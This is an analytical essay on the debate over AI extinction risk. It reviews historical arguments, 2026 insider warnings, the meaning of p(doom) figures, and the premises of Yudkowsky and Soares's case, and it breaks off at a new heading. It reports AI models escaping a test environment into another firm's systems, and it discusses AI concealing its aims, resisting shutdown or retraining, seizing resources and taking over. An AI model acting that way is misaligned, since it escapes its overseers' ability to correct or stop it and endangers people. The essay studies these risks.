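# Arguments for and against AI catastrophe, and the role of pessimism in expert judgement

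## What is predicted and who disagrees

Some researchers who build artificial intelligence think it may one day kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to decide its own future. Others think such forecasts have very little basis. The argument is about sixty years old, and for most of that time only a small number of statisticians, computer scientists, philosophers and science-fiction writers discussed it. It reached the mainstream news in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, with a warning that was viewed more than 100 million times.

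Forecasts of AI catastrophe are hard to judge because there are no past cases to count, and because the forecasters' temperaments, employers and reputations may influence their views. Readers have to assess both the argument and the person making it, and some vocabulary helps with each.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best people at nearly every mental task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. Many forecasts of catastrophe include recursive self-improvement, a fast route to superintelligence in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next.

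Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that a gap between a system's behaviour and its developers' intentions may appear only when the system gains autonomy or ability. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

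An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. The second case includes worlds where billions of people survive, perhaps comfortably, but have no say in what happens to them. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, distinguishes two routes to disaster that worry experts. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, or they could lose control of it. The long-running dispute is mostly about loss of control.

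A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term goes back at least to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and it spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. People often give a p(doom) without saying what period it covers. They also differ on what counts as doom. Scribner points out that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

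### From Good to *Pacing the Frontier*

The central idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not dwell on this condition, and the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of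 the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up the condition that Good had passed over. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that a machine of the sort Good described would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought governments could not prevent such a machine even if they were terrified of it, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a ban would only let someone else get there first. He also argued that people could not confine the machine safely, since a prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly would surely find a way out within some years of the prisoner's own time. He considered human extinction "one possibility" among several. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised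 to see it before 2005 or after 2030, a date that is still a few years away.

Those few pages already contain much of the later argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a superintelligent system would be hard to control and might take over the world to accomplish whatever goals it had. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, made a related case in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

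The Center for AI Safety brought the concern to governments with a one-sentence statement, announced in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also signed. The statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, which is presumably why so many people could agree to it, whether they put the risk at 1% or 90%. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) saw a paradox in the fact that the signatories included some of the most aggressive pursuers of the technology.

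The next large statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was published on 28 July with the names of 1,171 employees of leading AI developers. It cites the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. The signatories see a real risk that, if so, development will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and no tools exist for slowing everyone together, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By early August the number of signatories had reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

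The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the means to slow down later, if that became necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some of the reporting suggested a broader request. AFP's *AI leaders call for industry slowdown after security scare* described a petition for government help in slowing the release of the most advanced models. The signatories were not equally alarmed. In the attached personal comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race" in which survival depends on coordination. Laura Weidinger of Google also objected to a "mindless race", but on the milder ground that a technology that may matter as much as electricity should be introduced deliberately, with assurances on governance, safety and the public interest. The timing probably helped to collect signatures, because days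 earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for a total of three years, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. In the most repeated part of the post, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", and that senior people who chose careful words for the press expressed fear in private.

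Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic then publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance above 10% within ten years, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Both replies appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

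These replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim that AI developers believe they may be building something lethal, since Hubinger and Marks are well placed to confirm what their colleagues believe. They are much weaker evidence that the belief is correct, which short posts could do little to settle. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Coxon's own complaint was also more limited than the headlines. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety in order to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what a company under pressure to race would do next.

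Insiders have reportedly raised false alarms before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. One story about an anonymous engineer does not establish a track record, but it suggests that being close to the technology does not make a person's predicted dates reliable.

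The size of the audience does not prove the warning true or false. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference partly to public anger about data centres, which had grown through the year, and partly to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and they repeat it, so others hear it more often too. This can happen as easily with a true warning as with a false one.

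Politicians responded within two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for fellow senators. By then p(doom) had become a term for general readers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that a researcher who says "10%" may mean it as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while a member of the public hears it as an airline passenger would if the manufacturer's head of safety gave the same odds of a crash.

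### The range of positions

People disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, whether anyone can prevent it, whether the estimates are fit to guide policy, and why the forecasters are speaking out. Many positions are possible, and one person can hold some of them together.

The most pessimistic researchers regard catastrophe as close to certain. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the probability at 99.99%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares. As the title indicates, Yudkowsky's near-certainty is conditional on somebody building superintelligence with anything like present methods, and he concludes that nobody should build it that way.

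Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board the day after Coxon's post, thinks the risk is large and that work can reduce it. He wrote that week that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to "permanently lose control of it", and then most people could die. Hubinger holds a similar view. Both men fear the outcome that Yudkowsky fears, but unlike him, they think research at an AI company is a sensible use of time.

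A smaller risk may also justify effort. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given a range of zero to 10%, and signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who does not commit to any figure, makes the clearest argument for working on the problem without a high estimate. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains joining the advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute while not knowing how worried to be. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation (0.001 × 8.2 billion people). This result is the same whether the starting risk is 2% or 50%, as long as 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If it meant a thousandth of a 10% risk, the result would be about 820,000. Gowers only supposes the 0.1% reduction and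 does not estimate what mathematicians can achieve.

Klainerman comes close to another view, that the forecasts are too speculative to guide policy. Klainerman grants that present systems can improve parts of their own machinery, but argues that they come nowhere near the self-sustaining acceleration Good and Vinge had in mind, and that those who predict an intelligence explosion must explain how one would work. Klainerman calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible, describes the politicians who answered Coxon with talk of federal oversight as panicked, and asks readers to separate serious concerns about present uses of AI from sweeping predictions that claim too much certainty. Other critics object only to the numbers. The headline of Wright (2026), *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, sums up the complaint. Hinton, who has offered 10% to 20%, more or less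 accepts it, saying that people who give such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling". The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that swapping estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation, but thinks a serious conversation about preventing AI from killing everyone is worth having. That seems right, because the lack of a sound method for calculating a risk is no reason to think the risk is small. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, calls any figure a wild guess, but makes an estimate of his own when he says that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

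Some critics say that talk of extinction serves the industry. When Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself and discussed a coordinated pause, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". Other critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that only the largest firms could bear. The September posts did appear weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. But some of these criticisms conflict. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a New York state legislator complained of technology companies that say one thing and pay lobbyists "to do the very opposite". A company that lobbies against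 regulation is unlikely to be issuing warnings in order to be regulated.

The charge also fits Coxon poorly, because he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, though he still owns equity in OpenAI. Good and Vinge had no AI company to promote. A commercial motive is a reason to discount a company's word and look for evidence that doesn't depend on it, but it cannot show that the warning is false.

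### Three meanings of "pessimism"

Critics often call the people who give high estimates pessimists, and the word can carry three different accusations.

"Pessimism" may describe a gloomy conclusion. Yampolskiy is a pessimist in this sense, as is a surveyor who reports that a house is about to fall down. The report may be wrong, but its gloominess is not evidence of that. Someone can reach a gloomy conclusion without having a gloomy temperament. Vinge listed extinction among the possible results of superhuman intelligence while professing "technological optimism" in the same essay.

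"Pessimism" may instead mean pessimism bias, which is giving a bad outcome a higher probability than the evidence warrants. This is the only one of the three meanings that is an error by definition. Bias cannot be judged from the size of the estimate alone. An estimate of 1% is too pessimistic if the evidence supports one in ten thousand, and an estimate of 60% is too optimistic if the evidence supports 90%. Bias cannot be judged from the outcome alone either, since a person can correctly predict a disaster for bad reasons.

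People also use "pessimism" to mean precaution, or guarding against a bad outcome because of the harm it would do, without necessarily thinking it likely. For example, people insure their homes against fire without expecting one. Gowers's reason for joining the panel is precautionary, and signing *Pacing the Frontier* is very weak evidence of someone's p(doom). Precaution can be foolish if it takes more money or effort than the protection is worth, or if it creates another danger. But then the mistake is in judging whether the precaution is worthwhile, and the probability estimate may still be sound.

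Much of the argument over "doomers" confuses these meanings. A critic sees that someone has reached a frightening conclusion, or wants to slow AI development, and infers that the person's estimate is distorted. To justify that charge, the critic has to say what probability the evidence supports, for which disaster and by what date.

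## Stating a forecast of catastrophe so that it can be judged

A forecast of catastrophe can be judged only if it specifies an outcome, a deadline and what it assumes people will do in the meantime. The warnings of autumn 2026 usually lacked at least one of these, and reporters sometimes left out details that the speaker had given.

### Outcome, deadline and conditions

Evan Hubinger's post on X is the most complete of the well-known forecasts. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduced it in full. The post says that AI "could kill all humans" and that Hubinger thinks this is ">10% within the next decade". The outcome is the death of everyone, and the deadline is about September 2036. Hubinger attached no condition, so the figure ought to cover every course that companies and governments might take, including a slowdown. The figure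 is also a lower bound, so a person who believed the chance was 60% could have written the same words.

Two writers changed the forecast within days. Maxwell added the phrase "without proper safeguards" in the opening sentence, which makes it a forecast about a world without them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but then restated it as a chance of destruction "by 2030", shortening the period from ten years to a little over four.

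Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Klainerman took this figure from an article in BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, and a paraphrase is not a reliable record of the exact condition Williams had in mind. The headline of a report in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) gives neither the percentage nor the condition. It translates as "Humans may face extinction in three years".

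We can't tell how worried someone is overall from a conditional forecast alone. To use invented numbers, if Williams thought that regulation or a slowdown had an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. If he thought such measures were 90% likely and would cut the risk to 1%, it would be about 8%, which is below Hubinger's. Surveyed experts also give very different forecasts under different conditions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

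Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives an outcome but no deadline. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he estimates "about a 50% chance we all die" because of the development of AI smarter than people, and adds that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. That range covers when the outcome will be decided, and the deaths could come later.

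Geoffrey Hinton's recent remarks are even less precise. Harford quotes a BBC interview in which Hinton called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Hinton could call 10% not unreasonable while holding a different estimate himself. On CNN in August, he had given a range of 10% to 20%. The quoted remarks include no date for doom and no definition of it.

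Paul Christiano has made both vague and fairly exact forecasts. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Two people could agree with that even if one put the chance at 2% and the other at 40%. In a November lecture he said that if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can, the chance of an AI takeover is "something like a coin flip". He also put the chance at "maybe 20 percent" that, within a year, misaligned AI stops a member of the audience from living normally, because that person is dead, enslaved or affected by collateral damage. The coin flip forecast is conditional, and only the 20% forecast has a deadline. The outcome in the 20% forecast is much broader than extinction, since collateral damage might mean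 a long power cut. Wilkins (2026) quoted both remarks in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* but began the article by applying the coin flip to "the next year or so".

People who repeat a forecast sometimes also change the outcome it refers to. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes to him a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Unless Amodei gave both estimates, someone has replaced a broad outcome with a narrow one.

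Researchers can make a forecast of catastrophe easier to judge by choosing an outcome that people could measure. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, counts an existential catastrophe as extinction or a fall in population or economic output below set levels. This definition is clear, but it leaves out a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost power.

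### Converting the dated figures to annual rates

Hubinger's and Williams's figures cover different lengths of time, so it helps to turn each into a chance per year. The simplest way is to assume a constant hazard, which means that the chance of extinction is the same in every year that people live to see. If that yearly chance is h, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)^T. A probability P over T years therefore corresponds to

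h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

A 10% risk over ten years is equivalent to a constant annual risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. A 70% risk over three years is equivalent to a constant annual risk of 1 − 0.3^(1/3), or about 33%. Dividing 70% by three would give only 23%, which is too low because each year's risk applies only to worlds that survived the years before. At 33% a year, out of 100 imagined worlds, 33 end in the first year, 22 of the remaining 67 in the second, and 15 of the remaining 45 in the third, for a total of 70.

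Yearly rates let us compare the two forecasts over the same period. Over three years, Hubinger's minimum comes to about 3% and Williams's forecast to 70%. Over ten years, Williams's rate would give 98%, provided that nobody regulated or slowed AI in that time. The same arithmetic shows the size of Shendruk's slip. A 10% chance by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year, more than twice the rate that Hubinger's words imply.

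Assuming a constant hazard is convenient, but it probably misdescribes what both men believe. Hubinger thinks today's models pose little risk and worries about later ones that can improve themselves. On that view, the yearly chance of catastrophe is well under 1% now and rises later. It might also fall again if people build a superintelligence that turns out to be safe, because much of the danger could then be over.

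Irving's and Hinton's figures cannot be converted to yearly risks because neither comes with a time period, T. A 50% risk is equivalent to a constant 29% a year over two years, 6.7% a year over ten or 1.4% a year over fifty. If Irving means 50% in total, with no time limit, the yearly risk must eventually fall towards zero, because a constant yearly risk would add up to near-certainty.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

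Shendruk thinks this arithmetic is wasted, because p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". A forecast of rain rests on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of aviation data, but extinction by AI has no such baseline. Shendruk argues that a better method would not help without data to apply it to, and that averaging many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. On this view, the percent sign makes a guess look like a measurement, though the number really rests on the speaker's reputation. Shendruk quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that forecasters of extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

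The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied expert forecasters and found many of them too vague to hold to account. His remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford objects that this way of scoring forecasts is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will be dead.

Survival does provide a little evidence, and how much depends on the forecast. Suppose everyone is alive in September 2036. If Hubinger's figure had been exactly 10%, he would have given that result a probability of 90%, while a sceptic who said 1% would have given it 99%. The ratio is 1.1, so ten years of survival would barely favour the sceptic. Williams gave people only a 30% chance of surviving three years without regulation or a slowdown. If they do survive three such years, the ratio in favour of a sceptic who gave them a 99% chance will be 3.3. If governments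 do regulate, nobody can score the forecast. Shendruk also points out that religions have predicted the end for thousands of years and have always been wrong. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because living people would see it however large the past risks had been.

A subjective probability measures a person's confidence rather than a frequency, so neither objection shows that the numbers are meaningless. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability is as confident that it will happen as that they would draw the only red ball from a bag of ten at random. The usual definition uses bets, and by that definition this person thinks 10p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. Nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct, but the comparison with the bag still works, even for an event that can happen only once.

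Other people can still criticise such a number. It is inconsistent to think extinction more likely by 2030 than by 2036, or more likely than "extinction or permanent disempowerment". A person's forecasts on nearer questions may also turn out to be badly calibrated. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that collected forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050. One aim was to learn whether people who are accurate over short periods are also accurate over long ones, which will take decades to answer fully.

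A subjective probability hides how firmly the person holds it. Irving compares the odds of survival to a coin flip, but says that the figure is not meant to be precise and reflects several unresolved, fundamental debates about AI. One good experiment on whether people can control a superintelligence might change Irving's estimate a lot, whereas a hundred more tosses of a coin known to be fair would not change the 50% chance of heads. Forecasters could avoid much of the false precision by giving a range and saying what would change their minds.

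Irving also argues that having a number is useful in practice because people must act before the debates are settled. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million and would certainly prevent a disaster costing £100 million. It is worth buying only if the disaster is more than 1% likely. An official who refuses to estimate the probability must still decide whether to buy the safeguard, and not buying it means acting as though the chance were below 1%. The official does not need an exact figure, since 5% and 50% both justify the purchase. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the federal government has for years required US insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. But an insurer who gets the price badly wrong can lose money and learn from it, while nothing comparable corrects a forecast of extinction.

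This reply justifies giving some probability, but it doesn't support Hubinger's figure over a sceptic's, so Shendruk's demand for evidence stands. It also doesn't address Harford's best point. Harford recalls a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but never asked whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, two people who both say 10% may be imagining disasters that call for quite different precautions.

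Stating a forecast in words instead of numbers does not solve the problem. Tetlock found that forecasters cannot be held to account for predictions as vague as "meaningful risk" in "the very near term". Christiano's estimate of 20% within a year may be badly wrong, but by November 2027 people will be able to see whether AI has disrupted ordinary life.

### Forecasting losses that people can observe

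The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) forecasts smaller disasters alongside large ones, so that at least some of its figures can be checked against events. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it on 11 September 2026, with Tetlock's involvement. Each week, the institute asks the four highest-scoring eligible AI models on an index of AI capability for their probabilities and publishes the median. Each model searches the web for itself and submits a short rationale with its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

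The most serious outcome is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or about 820 million people. The lower grades cover harms from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI. A harm can reach a grade through deaths or through equivalent illness or economic damage, with 100,000 deaths counted as equal to $220 billion in economic damage.

On 10 September the models' median probability for a catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, it was 1.1% by 2030 and 8.5% by 2050. Later that month Harford gave the AI figure for 2050 as under 5%, and a weekly update may explain the difference. On the assumption that AI would advance faster over the next six months than each model had forecast, the AI figure for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42,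 to roughly 0.67%.

These figures imply a yearly risk of about 0.14% from late 2027 to 2030, 0.29% from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% again in the second half of the century, which makes a constant hazard look doubtful. They also allow a fair comparison with Hubinger's forecast. The same curve gives a chance of about 2% by September 2036 for an outcome that includes extinction but is much broader, while Hubinger's minimum for extinction alone is five times as high.

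There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the models' forecasts. Their individual forecasts of catastrophe by 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%. All four models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they may make similar errors. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, on the Forecasting Research Institute's own benchmark. But nobody can yet test a forecast for 2050. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts had, so a model that matches superforecasters may still be a poor guide to this subject.

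Harford thinks that the smaller losses "might well tell us something about larger risks". They can at least show how well a forecaster predicts smaller losses, provided that people agree on what AI has caused, which can be difficult. In the comments on *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post about prediction markets, a reader asked whether a $1 trillion disaster would include the effect on technology companies when the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular. Two of the markets' questions had not explicitly excluded it.

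Extrapolating from small losses to extinction also assumes that both have the same causes. This is roughly true of earthquakes, so seismologists can estimate how often large ones will occur by counting small ones. The causes of AI accidents are more varied. Shendruk cites a database of more than 1,600 AI incidents, including a self-driving car that struck a child and a fraud that used faked video of a prime minister. Thousands more incidents like these would provide little evidence about whether a superintelligence would escape human control. OpenAI's models did only slight damage by AIRO's scale when they broke out of a test environment in July, but that incident is far more directly relevant to the question than a costly fraud.

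A lack of small losses could also be falsely reassuring. An AI system capable of taking over would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed, so a decade without serious incidents might mean that AI is safe or that dangerous systems are behaving well for now. A run of serious misalignment incidents would therefore be a stronger reason to raise an estimate of the probability of extinction than their absence would be to lower it.

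## Setting out the case for expecting catastrophe

The best-known argument that AI will kill everyone is the one Yudkowsky and Soares make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mix the argument with parables and a long story about a fictional AI called Sable, and they answer objections in an online supplement. Without the parables, it comes to five premises:

1. Unless someone stops them, companies will build AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task.
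2. Anything like today's training methods will give that AI goals nobody chose.
3. With almost any such goals, the AI will do better if it gains resources and people cannot shut it down.
4. A capable enough AI can hide its aims until it is able to defeat anyone who opposes it.
5. People get no second try, because the first failure at that level kills them.

The conditional claim in the book's title relies only on the last four premises, and adding premise 1 turns it into a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares need strong versions of the premises because they are nearly certain of disaster, while Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% can rest on much weaker ones.

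### AI comes to exceed people

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) lists the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give for the first premise. Some company executives openly plan to build superintelligence and expect to profit from it. AI that does AI research could speed up the work. No law of physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones, and chips switch so much faster than neurons fire that a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person.

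A mental advantage can also become a physical one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes a parable from the book he is reviewing, in which gods compete by designing species. The other gods mock the ape-god, whose apes have no claws or poison. The redwood-god argues that nobody can think their way into orbit, and that a species would first have to evolve a metabolism that makes rocket fuel, but humans reached the moon without evolving one.

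Yudkowsky and Soares give no date for superintelligence, and the premise does not depend on one. But the argument as a whole assumes that superintelligence will arrive before people know how to build it safely. If it were a century away, people might have learned how by then.

### Training produces goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Engineers set up a network of billions of numbers, called weights, which an optimisation procedure adjusts as it processes trillions of words. Engineers can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can work out from the finished weights what behaviour they will produce. Parents similarly know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

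Some people doubt that such a system could have goals at all. In a conversation with Yudkowsky that was recorded in January 2025 but never released, Gowers argued mainly that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now counts his arguments among those that make people who have studied the subject roll their eyes. The usual reply is that "wanting" need not involve feelings. The chess program Stockfish defends its queen, sets traps and exploits mistakes, so an opponent can predict its moves by treating it as something that wants to win. Companies reward the same kind of persistence when they train AI agents to complete long tasks despite obstacles.

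The goals may still differ from what the makers intended, because several goals can produce the same behaviour during training. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of human tastes in food. Human ancestors who liked sugar and fat ate well, because the sweet and fatty foods around them were nourishing. There had always been a gap between liking tasty food and eating healthily, but it mattered much more once technology offered new choices such as Oreos and Doritos.

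The book applies this to Mink, an imaginary chatbot that its makers train to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and forces them to chat happily all day. With one small complication, Mink prefers artificial chat partners and kills the human ones. With another, it finds strings of nonsense more engaging than conversation, much as opioids can affect people more strongly than ordinary pleasures do. Yudkowsky and Soares use these outcomes to show how little we can infer about the result from the makers' intention, and don't predict any of them.

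Kraus objects that evolution is a poor comparison because AI developers routinely pause training, test the model and change the process, which no one could do with evolution. Dog breeding may be a closer match, since breeders have turned wolves into animals that live safely with children. But breeders can watch each generation in the conditions where the dogs will live. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critique of the book, identifies a problem that remains despite Kraus's objection. Developers will train AI on tasks that are easy to grade, in situations where it cannot cause a disaster, and must then predict what it will do when it is far more intelligent and has many more options. The critique still finds the case much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

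Disaster is nearly certain only if training goes wrong almost every time, but the risk is serious as long as developers cannot tell whether it has gone wrong. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the split among leading AI scientists is a sign that the field is immature. They compare these scientists to physicists who still argue over basic principles while setting off larger and larger explosions. The field's immaturity is a good reason not to take comfort from the disagreement, but experts would also disagree if the danger were remote and the evidence thin.

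### Most goals reward gaining resources and avoiding shutdown

Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with different final goals would share many intermediate ones, much as drivers going to different places nearly all have to stop for fuel. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to a newly built superintelligence. If people shut it down, it probably won't achieve its goals, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival itself. More energy, matter and computing power would help with most goals. A rival superintelligence might take some of these resources or destroy the first one, which therefore has a reason to quickly stop people from building a rival. It would also prefer plans that leave few decisions to anyone else.

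An AI would not need to hate people to cause a catastrophe. In one ending to the Sable story, the AI expands its factories until their waste heat boils the oceans.

"Almost any goal" is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's (2012) original thesis that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of "a wide range" of final goals would pursue similar intermediary goals. A wide range might be 99% of possible goals or 20% of them. Yudkowsky and Soares need something close to 99%, because they also hold that nobody can steer which goals training will produce. They accept that a superintelligence could care deeply about people, but think hurried developers using present methods are very unlikely to build one that does.

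Even if instrumental convergence holds for 99% of possible goals, catastrophe is not nearly certain, because training does not pick goals at random. Most possible arrangements of bricks are useless as houses, but builders rarely produce a useless one. Someone who thinks that training usually gets close to the intended goal can therefore fully accept instrumental convergence and still expect most superintelligences to be safe. Near-certainty of catastrophe requires the strong forms of both premise 2 and premise 3.

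A weaker claim could still justify alarm if many developers build superintelligence. Suppose one such system in ten has dangerous goals, and each developer's result is independent of the others. With seven developers, the chance that at least one builds a dangerous system is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. The real figure could be lower if developers tend to succeed or fail together. The safe systems might also restrain any dangerous ones.

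*Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper in decision theory, tests the thesis more formally by supposing that an agent's basic desires are random. It finds that rational agents would then tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and keep more options open later. It does not find a general tendency towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources, which are also on Bostrom's list. The tendencies it does find support part of premise 3, since an agent that wants to keep its desires and options has some reason to resist retraining, but they are much weaker than a drive to take over the world.

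Yudkowsky and Soares also have to explain why an AI that took control would leave nobody alive. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free* challenged them on whether an AI would "care so little about humans" that it would kill everyone. An AI that controlled a large part of the universe could keep people alive with a tiny fraction of its resources, so even slight concern for them might be enough.

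*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* answers that slight concern is unlikely to be the right kind. People who want to preserve nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise change them. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them instead. Elon Musk's company xAI hopes that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would keep people because they are interesting, but *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* argues that such an AI might find something else more interesting.

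These examples make a good future look unlikely if people get an AI's goals slightly wrong. They support a forecast of existential catastrophe better than a forecast of extinction, since people survive in several of them, though altered or confined.

### A capable system can hide its aims and win

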